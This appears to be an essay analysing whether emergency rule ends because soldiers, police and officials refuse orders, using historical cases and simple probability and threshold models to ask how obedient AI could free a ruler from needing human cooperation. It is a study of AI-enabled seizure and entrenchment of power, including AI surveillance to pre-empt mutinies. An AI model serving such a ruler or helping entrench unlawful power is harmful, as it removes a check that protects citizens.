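President Ferdinand Marcos put the Philippines under martial law in September 1972 and formally ended it on 17 January 1981. Malacañan Palace's *Proclamation No. 2045* ended martial law but kept in effect his order for the armed forces to suppress rebellion. People held for rebellion or subversion still had no right to habeas corpus. Every decree Marcos had issued remained law unless he changed it or the National Assembly expressly repealed it.

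Marcos lifted martial law less than a month before a visit by Pope John Paul II, and Rappler says he wanted to minimise the pope's criticism of his government. UP Diliman's *Lifting of Martial Law* (2024) says that wider and growing criticism forced him to act, and that he kept his extraordinary powers under the 1973 constitution. Benigno Aquino, his best-known rival, called the lifting a cruel deception.

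An assassin killed Aquino in 1983, and the public turned further against Marcos. He called an early presidential election for February 1986 and claimed victory over Aquino's widow, Corazon, amid widespread reports of fraud. On 22 February the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, broke with Marcos and took refuge in two military camps in Manila. Huge crowds surrounded the camps to protect the rebels. Troops sent against the rebels held back or changed sides, and on 25 February Marcos fled the country.

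This was *defection*, in which a unit or institution joins the ruler's opponents or declares itself neutral. It is the only one of the five endings in which people who enforced the regime clearly brought it down. They had help from the election, which had given the officers an alternative president to support, and from the crowds, because loyal troops would have had to attack civilians to reach the officers. But Marcos had already survived criticism and a disputed vote, and he fell when he could no longer count on the army.

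The table separates the two Philippine endings, because very different things brought them about.

| Case | What ended it | Refusal by those who enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1944 | The president, after pressure from civilian officials and as the threat of invasion faded | No refusal by soldiers; a judge defied the army without ending martial law |
| India, 1977 | The prime minister called an election and lost | No sign that it caused the election; possibly in the background at the handover |
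| Poland, 1983 | The generals judged the opposition contained | No sign of it |
| Taiwan, 1987 | The president, amid protests and concern about US opinion | Possibly feared; no direct evidence |
| Philippines, 1981 (in law only) | The president, before a papal visit and under criticism | No sign of it |
| Philippines, 1986 (in fact) | Part of the army defected after a disputed election | The decisive cause |

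### When a ruler only fears refusal

A defender of premise 3 can object that this table counts only visible refusals. Suppose a general tells the president in private that conscripts have fired on crowds in two cities and will not do it in a third. The next morning the president announces an election in the name of national reconciliation. No soldier has disobeyed, and the newspapers praise the decision as voluntary. But the president would not have announced the election if he or she had commanded machines that would fire in the third city.

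This objection is serious, and it applies to every ending that looks like a free choice. But if we assume that rulers made every such choice because they feared refusal, no ending could count against premise 3, and history would no longer support it either. We need evidence that would differ depending on whether the ruler was afraid or merely satisfied.

Timing is one kind of evidence. A ruler who fears that the police will stop obeying should give way while protest is growing and the police are under strain. But Jaruzelski freed Wałęsa and lifted martial law after the protests had failed, when his forces had less to do than at any time since December 1981, and Gandhi called her election when the opposition was close to surrender. Taiwan fits better, since Chiang announced his decision nine days after the opposition openly broke the law. Still, timing alone cannot show whose behaviour worried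 him, because a president who feared bad headlines in Washington would have acted on the same day.

The size of a concession is also evidence of whether the ruler feared losing the army. A ruler with that fear has to concede enough to remove the soldiers' reason to disobey. Marcos in 1981 and Jaruzelski in 1983 formally ended martial law but kept most of its powers, as if they were dealing with critics and not with a mutiny. Gandhi's case is harder to classify. She risked losing power entirely when little seemed to be forcing her to, which looks more like a miscalculation or a change of heart than a retreat.

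Private records are better evidence than either, because rulers rarely admit in public that they doubt their own soldiers. Hawaii's records are unusually good. The letters, the legal memorandum and the court testimony show officials arguing about invasion, labour and the powers of judges. They disagreed about who had the right to command, but both sides assumed the troops would obey. For India, the recollections of Gandhi's advisers reach us second hand, but they describe what she said in the weeks when she made up her mind. For Taiwan, a record of Chiang asking his security chiefs whether they could arrest the new party's founders, and of their answers, would be better evidence than any argument from dates.

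Rulers may also reveal their fears by raising soldiers' pay, moving popular commanders to distant posts, or building a second force to watch the first. These signs are easy to misread. Military funding and personnel grew under Marcos, according to EBSCO's *Marcos Declares Martial Law in the Philippines*, but he was also fighting insurgents and would have needed more soldiers anyway. In India, Shah notes, paramilitary forces had grown up as rivals to the army before 1975. Whatever the reason for building them, they made the prime minister less dependent on General Raina.

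The expectation that people will refuse orders can also limit an emergency without ending it. Gandhi and her advisers sometimes talked about a presidential system and a one-party state, but Jaffrelot and Anil found no serious effort to create either. They attribute this to the constitutional limits she had chosen to work within. Doubts about how judges, officials or the army would react could also have contributed. If so, the risk of refusal made the Emergency less extreme than it might have been, much as Emmons's objections did in Hawaii. This benefit of human staff is different from the one premise 3 describes.

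### How much of premise 3 survives

These five cases give little support to the general premise that emergencies end because enforcers refuse to cooperate. Refusal was decisive in only one, five years after the emergency had legally ended. It may have been a background factor in Taiwan and at the handover in India. In Poland and Hawaii, the enforcers obeyed throughout. Five famous cases cannot show how often refusal ends emergencies, but they show that emergencies have ended in several other ways.

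Elections have the best record of those other ways. In India, as later in Hungary, voters removed the government and the next parliament was free to choose which measures to keep. Courts did much less. In Hawaii, Judge Metzger ruled against the army in 1944 but it carried on regardless, and the Supreme Court ruled only after martial law had ended. Outside pressure probably helped bring about the formal end of martial law in the Philippines in 1981, and perhaps in Poland and Taiwan, but it was much less effective at making rulers give up power. The ruler's own calculation mattered almost everywhere, and it explains nearly all of the decision to end martial law in Poland.

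A narrower version of the premise still holds. When a ruler is determined to stay and has blocked the other ways of ending his rule, refusal to enforce his orders may be the only way left. Marcos had kept his decrees, could detain people for subversion without court review, and claimed victory in an election that much of the country believed he had lost. Only the army's defection removed him. Judging whether this happens often enough to support the argument about AI requires looking at more cases, including the failed 1991 coup in the Soviet Union and the martial law that South Korea's president declared in 2024.

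The narrower version may be enough for the AI argument, which is about rulers who do not want to leave. The Philippines is the only case here in which obedient machines would very probably have changed the outcome. In Poland they would have changed nothing, because Jaruzelski's human forces obeyed him anyway. In India and Hawaii, the result would have depended on whom the machines obeyed. If they took orders from whoever lawfully held the office, they would have obeyed India's new prime minister in March 1977 and stopped enforcing martial law in Hawaii when Roosevelt ended it. If they obeyed Gandhi or Richardson personally, they could have kept enforcing that person's orders despite the election or Roosevelt's decision.

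## Why rulers depend on other people's cooperation

A ruler can depend completely on people who never disobey him, just as a pilot depends on an engine that never fails. General Jaruzelski's forces obeyed him throughout martial law in Poland, but he still needed them, which is all that Premise 1 requires.

### Power as obedience

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1552, Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man could oppress a million. He reasoned that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must supply the eyes he spies with and the arms he beats them with. They therefore don't need to fight him to be free. In the English translation titled *Anti-Dictator*, La Boétie's advice is "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

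La Boétie also warned that when a leader has protected people in a crisis, they may get into the habit of obeying him and grant him special powers. La Boétie thought this unwise, because it moves the leader from a position where he was doing good to one where he may do harm.

In the 1740s the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that rulers also need the cooperation of their own guards. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government*, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume used "opinion" mainly to mean their belief that the government was useful and had a right to rule.

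Rulers can pay or frighten their guards, but Hume argued that payment and fear work only for someone who already has authority. One man's bodily strength does not reach far, so people fear a tyrant only because they expect others to carry out his threats. This was true of every ruler Hume could have known about. But a man who owned ten thousand armed machines could frighten a city even if nobody in it believed he had any right to rule, so Hume's argument would not apply to him.

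Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, made the most systematic case that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: legitimacy, the number of people who help, their skills, their habits and beliefs, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, and a ruler who wants more detailed control needs more helpers. By this reasoning, a night-time curfew should take more people to enforce than a tax on imports, because someone has to police every street.

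Punishment has limits too. A government can jail striking railway workers, but the trains stay in the depot until someone agrees to drive them. But Sharp thought refusal works only if it is widespread and people keep it up while the government punishes them. They usually need organisations of their own, such as unions or churches, because a ruler can deal with isolated people one by one.

Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that dividing society into rulers and subjects is too simple. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both a boss and subordinates. Workers are divided by pay and status, and many of them benefit from the system that others want to bring down. Martin also argues that Sharp neglected technology. A town that can feed itself can hold out longer than one that relies on outside supplies, and telephones help people organise in a way that television does not.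 If so, a ruler's dependence on cooperation varies with technology and could fall a long way without any change in human nature.

La Boétie and Sharp are writing about the cooperation of the whole population, including the farmers who feed the army. Premise 1 covers only the people who carry out the ruler's orders. A government that automated its police would still need people or machines to grow food.

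### Arendt's exception for robot soldiers

Arendt distinguished power from violence more sharply than any of these writers. Power, in her sense, belongs to people acting together, so it always needs many people. Violence "up to a point can manage without them" because it relies on instruments. A robber with a gun can make a bank clerk obey instantly, but he does not govern anyone.

Arendt used this distinction to explain why revolutions can succeed. Governments have always had far better weapons than crowds, but this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. Once soldiers and police refuse, the weapons can change hands within hours, as they did in Hungary's 1956 uprising. During the French protests of 1968, President Charles de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals. She thought he went to win their support with concessions, and that he would have stayed in Paris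 if giving orders had been enough.

Arendt wrote that no government "exclusively based upon the means of violence" has ever existed, and that even a totalitarian ruler needs the secret police and its informers as a basis of power. She thought only robot soldiers could change the "fundamental ascendancy of power over violence". They would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might allow "one man with a pushbutton at his disposal" to destroy anyone he liked. Even under slavery, the most despotic rule she knew of, slaves always outnumbered their masters. In her view, the masters kept control because they were organised and stood together, rather than because they had better weapons.

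The passage is narrower than premise 4 because it only describes a man who can destroy people. Elsewhere in the essay, Arendt insists that power can never grow out of the barrel of a gun. If a clerk refused to issue ration cards, a robot soldier could shoot the clerk, but the cards would still not go out. To need nobody, a ruler would have to automate the office work too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this wider claim. It says dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if AI that followed their commands could perform the state's key functions.

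Arendt's essay is also a reason for caution about predicting when machines will replace soldiers. In 1969 she quoted a prediction that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years", which did not happen.

### The objection that a small group is enough

La Boétie himself supplied the main objection to premise 1. He wrote that four or five men keep the tyrant in place, six hundred profit under them, and under the six hundred are six thousand who run the provinces and the finances. Below these, perhaps millions have some small stake in the regime. If he was right, a ruler can oppress a million people without their consent by satisfying the few men at the top, who satisfy the next layer in turn.

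Selectorate theory is the modern form of this idea. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone who has a chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. If its members defect and the ruler cannot quickly replace them, the ruler loses power.

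When King Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate, meaning the people with a say in choosing the ruler, was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was nearly every adult citizen, since almost anyone had a tiny chance of rising in politics. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had universal suffrage, but his winning coalition, the supporters he needed to stay in power, consisted of the Republican Guard and his kinsmen.

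A ruler with a small winning coalition can afford to bribe its members individually, with favors such as contracts or protection from the law. Good schools or honest courts would be a waste to him because most of the benefit would go to people whose support he does not need. With a large coalition, each bribe becomes too small to matter, and policies that help everyone are a cheaper way to keep support.

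A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also very loyal. Suppose a ruler depends on 100 supporters drawn from a million eligible people. If one of the 100 helps a rival into power, and the rival then picks supporters at random, the defector has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a place in the new coalition. If only 200 people were eligible, the chance would be 1 in 2. When the pool is a million, a coalition member has good reason to stay loyal even to a ruler who pays badly. This is why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rulers who care only about staying in office to prefer rigged elections in which everyone can vote.

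*Political Life Cycles*, a newer work in the same tradition by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, models how a coalition's loyalty to its leader changes over time. When the public revolts, the coalition decides whether to suppress the revolt or let it succeed. Members of a new leader's coalition don't know whether they will keep their places. Of the 21 ministers Fidel Castro appointed in 1959, for example, six were out within two years. Supporters who survive these early purges can expect years of rewards, so they become more willing to put down a revolt. Someone who had just seized control in an AI crisis would therefore be most exposed in the first months, and would gain most from obedient machines then.

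Selectorate theory does not show that rulers can manage with few people. Saddam Hussein needed the Republican Guard to stay in office, but he also needed clerks and engineers to keep the country running. He could replace any one clerk within a week, but not all of them at once. The theory is therefore consistent with premise 1 but weakens the usual inference from it, because most of the people a ruler needs have no leverage unless they act together. Nor can we use the theory to work out how large a coalition a particular ruler needs, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues admit that coalition size is difficult to estimate.

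A few irreplaceable people and a large, replaceable workforce limit a ruler in different ways. Two simple models with invented numbers illustrate how automation would affect each limit.

### The chain model

A *required post* is a position whose holder must act for an order to take effect. Suppose an order to detain an opposition leader must pass through *n* required posts, including those of a minister, a government lawyer, a records clerk and a police commander. If each holder refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others, the order takes effect with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*.

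If an order needs cooperation at 20 posts and the chance of refusal at each is 5 percent, its chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The order probably fails, even though each person is very likely to obey. If machines that never refuse take over 15 of the posts, only five people remain and the chance of success rises to 0.95^5, or about 77 percent.

*Implementation*, a study of a US federal programme in Oakland, used the same kind of arithmetic to explain why government projects often disappoint. Each project needed many separate clearances. Even when each clearance was likely and nobody was resisting tyranny, the chance of success fell sharply as the number of clearances grew.

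The effect of automation depends heavily on which posts the ruler automates. Suppose that at 15 of the 20 posts the work is routine and only 1 percent of people would refuse, while at the other five, where someone signs the warrant or makes the arrest, 16 percent would. The order again succeeds about 36 percent of the time. Automating the 15 routine posts raises the success rate only to about 42 percent, while automating the other five raises it to about 86 percent. The share of government jobs that AI can do would therefore be a poor measure of how much it frees a ruler from refusal.

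The model also assumes that one refusal blocks the order, but real rulers don't stop that easily. If they can dismiss whoever refuses and try one replacement, who is just as likely to refuse, the chance of being blocked at each post falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. The order then gets through all 20 posts about 95 percent of the time, without any machines. Rulers who can easily replace people therefore have less to gain from AI, at least for orders that can wait for a replacement.

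### The headcount model

Patrolling a city is different, because no particular officer has to turn up as long as enough of them do. Even so, a modest fall in each officer's willingness to comply can turn near-certain success into near-certain failure. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 enforcers and needs 600. If each complies independently with probability 0.7, about 700 will come to work, give or take 15, and the ruler is nearly certain to have enough. If the probability falls to 0.55, about 550 will come, and the chance of reaching 600 is less than one in a thousand.

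Now suppose that machines do most of the work, so the ruler needs only 60 of the 1,000 officers. Success is nearly certain whether each officer's chance of being willing is 0.7 or 0.55. Even if that chance were only 0.08, the ruler would get the 60 about 99 times in 100.

Most of this safety comes from the 940 spare officers. A government that automates its police may want to save money on their wages. The last column of the table shows what happens if it keeps only 100 people.

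| Chance that each person complies | Needs 600 of 1,000 | Needs 60 of 1,000 | Needs 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Nearly certain | Nearly certain | About 99% |
| 55% | Less than 0.1% | Nearly certain | About 18% |

If the government went further and kept only the 60 people it needed, all 60 would have to obey. At a compliance rate of 70 percent, the chance of that would be close to zero. In practice the government would try to keep the 60 most loyal, but such a small force would leave little margin for misjudging their loyalty.

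### How refusal spreads

People watch one another when deciding whether to obey, but in both models they decide independently. A soldier who might face a court martial for refusing alone probably won't face one if the whole regiment refuses.

In the extreme case, all enforcers do the same thing. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that all 1,000 comply and a 30 percent chance that none do. A ruler then succeeds 70 percent of the time whether he needs 600 of them or 60. Reducing the number needed doesn't help him, although it helped a lot in the headcount model when willingness fell to 55 percent. He could eliminate the 30 percent risk of failure only by needing no enforcers at all. In the chain model, however, the ruler benefits when officials act alike. If all 20 officials always make the same choice and refuse 5 percent of the time, the order succeeds 95 percent of the time, compared with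 36 percent when they decide separately.

Most real groups fall between these extremes. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gives each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes and other choices where going first is risky, and it also fits a mutiny.

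Suppose each of 100 soldiers will refuse an order once a certain number of others have refused, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The soldier with threshold 0 refuses first, which is enough for the soldier with threshold 1 to refuse, and so on until all 100 have refused. If the soldier with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first soldier would still refuse, but nobody would follow, and the mutiny would end with one arrest. A survey would find almost no difference between the two groups.

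Granovetter also considered a group of 100 people drawn at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. There is a 37 percent chance that nobody in the group has a threshold of zero, so nobody acts. There is a further 14 percent chance that exactly one person has a threshold of zero and nobody has a threshold of one, so only that person acts. So at most one person acts in just over half of all such groups, although the same population could also produce a group in which everyone does.

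Friendship changes the result too. Suppose a soldier will refuse once half of his group of 100 has refused, and 48 have. If he has 20 friends in the group, 15 of them have refused, and he counts friends double, it feels to him as if 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, have refused, so he joins them. But friendships can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's team used a computer to simulate friendships in the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was that only one person acted.

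In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) explains why nobody can see such a cascade coming. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, because speaking up is dangerous. Their silence makes the opposition look weaker, which keeps others silent. A small event can persuade a few people to speak, which makes it safer for others to join them.

Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977 a CIA study described the country as an island of stability, and sixteen months later the shah had left the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, hardly foresaw the shah's fall any better. As late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. *Now out of Never* applies the same explanation to the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, where people had misled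 even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising.

Rulers also do not know whether soldiers will obey, so they may expect refusal even when no soldier is planning it. Machines that reliably obeyed would remove the refusals and much of this uncertainty.

Automation might also stop a cascade without replacing many people. In the example with thresholds from 0 to 99, a ruler who replaced only the soldier with threshold 1 would limit the mutiny to one person, even though 99 of the soldiers would still be human. No ruler could know which soldier that was, but a ruler might use AI surveillance to find the first few people to act and remove them before others noticed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government.

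The one-soldier result probably overstates how much depends on a single person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome depend less on exactly who is in the group. If a soldier sometimes refuses on impulse, that refusal can replace the one a removed soldier would have made, so refusal keeps spreading. A ruler would then have to remove more than one person to be safe.

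### What the models leave out

All these models assume that people differ only in their thresholds. Kuran instead gives each person a weight, because a lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more to a government than a peasant in a remote region. A model with weights would behave like the chain model where a few people are crucial and like the headcount model elsewhere.

The models also treat refusal as a yes-or-no choice about a fixed order, which leaves out friction and the way anticipated refusal changes the orders a ruler gives. If a ruler settles for a curfew because too many police would refuse to shoot, the models count the curfew as a success, even though the prospect of refusal prevented a massacre.

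The chain model also leaves out how automation may change the willingness of the remaining people to cooperate. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz points out that someone still has to build, program and maintain drones, so no tyrant is fully independent. But he thinks a programmer or an electrician can justify that work much more easily than a soldier can justify killing dissenters. If he is right, each of the five people left in the model might refuse 1 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The order would then succeed about 95 percent of the time, up from 77 percent, even though the same number of people could still stop it.

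## When soldiers and police refuse

According to premise 2, the people who carry out emergency rule can refuse, and sometimes do. Soldiers and police officers are a hard test of this premise because they are trained to obey and can go to prison for disobeying. A soldier who refuses also often stands beside armed colleagues who are still following orders.

The best recent evidence comes from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament. The attempt failed within hours. Two years of hearings and trials have produced a detailed record of who received which orders and what they did.

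### South Korea, 3 and 4 December 2024

Yoon attempted a *self-coup*, in which a leader already in office unlawfully seizes extra power, often by declaring an emergency. He maintains that he wanted to warn an opposition-controlled parliament, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). *Testing Democratic Resilience* (Won, 2025) reports that a special counsel, who investigated the case separately from the ordinary prosecutors, concluded that Yoon wanted to eliminate his political opponents and had been planning this since October 2023.

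South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly asks for it. The opposition held more than the 151 of 300 seats needed. To maintain martial law, Yoon therefore had to keep lawmakers out of the chamber or remove those who got in.

Most of the times given below come from Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025) and *조성현 대령의 그날* (2026), a reconstruction of one colonel's night by the Korean news weekly 한겨레21.

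| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | General Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, tells Colonel Cho Sung-hyun to get ready to assemble troops |
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:46 | Colonel Kim Moon-sang refuses to let military helicopters into Seoul's airspace, the first of three refusals |
| 23:40 | The helicopters reach the National Assembly |
| 00:32 to 00:36 | Yoon phones Lee three times and tells him to have soldiers carry the lawmakers out |
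| 00:42 | Lee orders Cho to send men into the main building and drag the lawmakers out |
| 01:02 | The National Assembly votes to end martial law |
| 01:04 | Fifty more of Cho's soldiers reach the north end of Seogang Bridge, across the river from parliament |
| About 01:20 | Cho tells them to wait there |
| About 04:30 | The cabinet formally lifts martial law |

Cho at first told Lee that he understood the order to remove the lawmakers. About a minute later he called back and asked Lee to reconsider, saying that his unit could not do this alone and that Lee should talk to the special forces, who were also at parliament. Around that time, fifteen of Cho's men climbed the wall into the grounds. Cho later testified that he never passed the order on to them. When a prosecutor asked why he had not carried it out, he said he didn't know the law but had clearly felt that he should not do it.

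Cho's halt at the bridge, which made him famous, cannot have helped parliament to vote. His troops got there two minutes after the vote, and he told them to wait about a quarter of an hour later. His silence at 00:42 may have helped, because the men already in the grounds still had twenty minutes to act. The halt could have mattered afterwards, because martial law stayed in force for another three hours and Lee might have used fresh troops against the lawmakers.

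### Which posts mattered

Kim Moon-sang held a required post in the strict sense, since the helicopters needed his approval to cross Seoul. He refused because the people asking would not say clearly what the flight was for. Won estimates that he delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Wang (2025) argues in *Who do the soldiers stand for?* that martial law would probably have succeeded if the helicopters had come 40 minutes earlier, Cho's men had crossed the bridge, and the special forces had quickly dragged the lawmakers out.

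The helicopters still arrived 82 minutes before the vote. Determined soldiers could probably have cleared the chamber in that time, so Kim's delay explains the failure only in combination with the hesitation of the troops on the ground. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki had orders to remove lawmakers and disperse the crowd, and Won describes his response as passive. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis*, a commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians. Parliamentary staff had also blocked the doors with furniture.

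Vague orders made it easier to hold back. A retired general told The Diplomat that field commanders had received broad instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly", with no rules on the use of force. An officer can do very little under such an order and still not openly disobey it. This kind of friction seems to have been more common that night than open refusal. Won describes most soldiers and police as half-hearted, and only some as actively resisting.

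Military lawyers were more direct. General Yeo In-hyung, who ran the Defense Counterintelligence Command, ordered his troops to seize the National Election Commission's computer servers. His legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six other members of her office objected that this would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, Ryu Ga-young, reported that an order to set up a joint command room with the police was illegal. The corps sent no troops, although other corps did.

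A lawyer's objection is weaker than an air controller's refusal because a commander can act without legal advice. The objection in the 1st Corps worked because the commanders listened to it. Prosecutors have since charged the defence ministry's head of legal affairs with failing to give the minister the advice he needed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, carried out only part of what Yoon wanted. He sent officers to the National Assembly, but he did not arrest lawmakers or trace the politicians, journalists and judges on a list he had received. Yoon also called Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, and told him to help with the arrests, but Hong ignored the instruction.

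Most refusals in Seoul only slowed orders down, whereas in the chain model a single refusal blocks an order. The delay gave parliament time to vote, and all 190 members present voted to end martial law.

The vote also gave the soldiers a lawful reason to leave, and they withdrew soon afterwards. But as Won points out, the president ignored a similar resolution that parliament passed in 1952. If the army had stayed loyal to Yoon after 01:02, he could have tried the same thing.

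### The generals who obeyed

Every senior commander Yoon relied on that night carried out at least some of his orders. In September 2026 a Seoul court convicted five former commanders of sending troops to parliament and the election commission and of organising teams to arrest politicians. It sentenced Yeo to 18 years in prison, Lee to 15, the head of the Defense Intelligence Command to 12, the army chief of staff to ten and Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, to nine (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026).

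Wang, writing during the first trials, noticed that lieutenant colonels and colonels spoke openly about the orders, while generals denied them or stayed vague. Wang suggests that the generals were older, had all graduated from the military academy and owed their promotions to the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun. None of the field officers had attended the academy.

This explanation is plausible, but we can't tell which difference mattered, since the same few people differed in all these ways at once. The minister had also picked the generals for their posts, presumably because he expected them to obey. If so, their obedience reflects his selection and doesn't show that generals are more obedient than colonels in general.

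Some of the testimony conflicts. General Lee denied receiving an order to remove lawmakers, but Colonel Cho said Lee had passed one on to him. Kwak was the only general who testified that Yoon had given the order. Kim Hyun-tae, the colonel who led the special forces unit that broke into the building, told reporters that Kwak had asked whether Kim's men could drag lawmakers out before their number reached 150. Two months later, Kim told the Constitutional Court that he had received no order to drag anyone out.

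How much force Yoon wanted is also disputed. Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that he told Lee to break down the doors, by shooting if necessary. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. It chose life imprisonment over the death penalty partly because it found that he had tried to limit physical force and that there had been hardly any violence, according to the Korean reporter 한 (2026), in *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열*. If the court is right, the soldiers were restrained partly because they were obeying orders, and nobody learned how they would have responded to an order to fire on the crowd.

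The appeals court has finished hearing the case over Yoon's life sentence and will rule on 26 January 2027. Prosecutors again asked for the death penalty. Yoon has also received a seven-year sentence, now final, for obstructing his own arrest. On 4 December 2026, an appeals court reduced another of his sentences from 30 years to 23, for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

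### The colonel on trial

In September 2025 Colonel Cho received a medal for defending the constitution. He turned down a special promotion to brigadier general. On 19 August 2026 a second special counsel charged him with playing an important part in the insurrection.

The charge against Cho concerns what he did before he hesitated. On Lee's orders, he had called up a counter-terrorism unit, told it to carry blank ammunition and sent it to the National Assembly with batons. After Cho asked Lee to reconsider the order to remove lawmakers, Lee told him to clear a path through the crowd so that the special forces could bring the lawmakers out. Cho has testified that he passed this order on.

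The first special counsel knew all this and decided not to charge Cho. That team reasoned that he had quickly undone the unlawful situation he had helped to create, and that this had contributed decisively to ending martial law early. The second team argues that he had heard Yoon's speech, knew there was no military emergency, and accepted that his troops might paralyse parliament. Cho's lawyers say he thought the deployment was a surprise drill and deliberately kept the later troops at the bridge.

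Cho's trial opened on 12 November 2026, and the judges criticised how prosecutors presented witness statements that the defence had not accepted (박, *'서강대교 회군' 조성현 첫 재판*, 2026). A week later the Supreme Court partly overturned former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction, holding that prosecutors must strictly prove, for each act, that the defendant meant to subvert the constitution. That standard may help Cho. In October a court had also acquitted two former generals of involvement in planning martial law at a fast-food restaurant (The Korea Herald, *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint*, 2026).

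The result affects how future officers behave. An officer who expects to be forgiven for stopping halfway has a reason to stop. One who expects prison even after stopping might refuse from the start, which would be better, but might also decide it is too late to turn back. Most of the useful refusals in Seoul came from people who had already obeyed an earlier order.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials announced a state of emergency and took power from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they had confined to his holiday home in Crimea. They included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. Formally, they commanded every soldier and police officer in the country, and by mid-morning they had tanks in Moscow.

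The emergency committee had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. Yeltsin went to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and declared the committee illegal. A few tank crews changed sides and took up positions to protect the building, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it.

The committee's commanders prepared an assault for the second night, to be led by Alpha, the KGB's commando unit. Alpha's officers inspected the area, concluded that an attack would kill a great many civilians, and refused to take part. The heads of the air force and the paratroopers had also turned against the plan. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night. On 21 August Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov ordered the troops out of Moscow.

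The leaders of the army and the KGB could not get a few hundred commandos to storm the building. Members of the committee later denied ever giving a final order to attack. If that is true, this was anticipated refusal, because the commandos had already made their position clear.

### Peru, 1992 and 2022

Two Peruvian presidents tried to dissolve Congress unlawfully, thirty years apart. The armed forces supported the first and abandoned the second.

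Alberto Fujimori announced on 5 April 1992 that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. He had already arranged this with senior commanders. Troops and tanks surrounded Congress, soldiers held opposition politicians, and the chiefs of the armed forces and the police publicly backed him. Polls found that most Peruvians approved, because many were tired of a corrupt Congress and frightened of the Shining Path guerrillas. Fujimori replaced the constitution the next year and stayed in office until 2000.

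On 7 December 2022, a few hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him, President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. He also declared a curfew. Several of his ministers resigned almost at once. The armed forces and the police said in a joint statement that the constitution did not allow him to dissolve Congress in these circumstances and that they would not support it. Congress removed him that afternoon with 101 of its 130 votes. His own police escort took him to a police station instead of the Mexican embassy, where he had apparently hoped to find asylum. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than eleven years in prison.

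Fujimori and Castillo both broke the constitution, so its wording cannot explain why the army treated them differently. Fujimori was popular and had an agreement with the generals, while Castillo was unpopular and seems to have had none.

Refusing to serve Castillo as an unlawful ruler did not make the Peruvian army and police reluctant to use force. In the following weeks they killed dozens of people who were protesting against his removal and against the new president, Dina Boluarte, whom they considered lawful.

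### Beijing 1989 and Myanmar since 2021

China's government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, after weeks of student protests. Crowds blocked the first columns of troops, which the army then pulled back. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his soldiers into the capital on a spoken order. Seven retired senior officers signed a letter asking the army to stay out.

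The government had Xu arrested, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. His soldiers marched under other officers. The leadership also brought in units from several other parts of the country, so it did not depend on any one unit. On the night of 3 June these troops shot their way through the streets to Tiananmen Square. They killed at least several hundred people, and nobody outside the government knows the full number. Xu's refusal was braver than most of those in Seoul, but it changed very little because his superiors had time to replace him.

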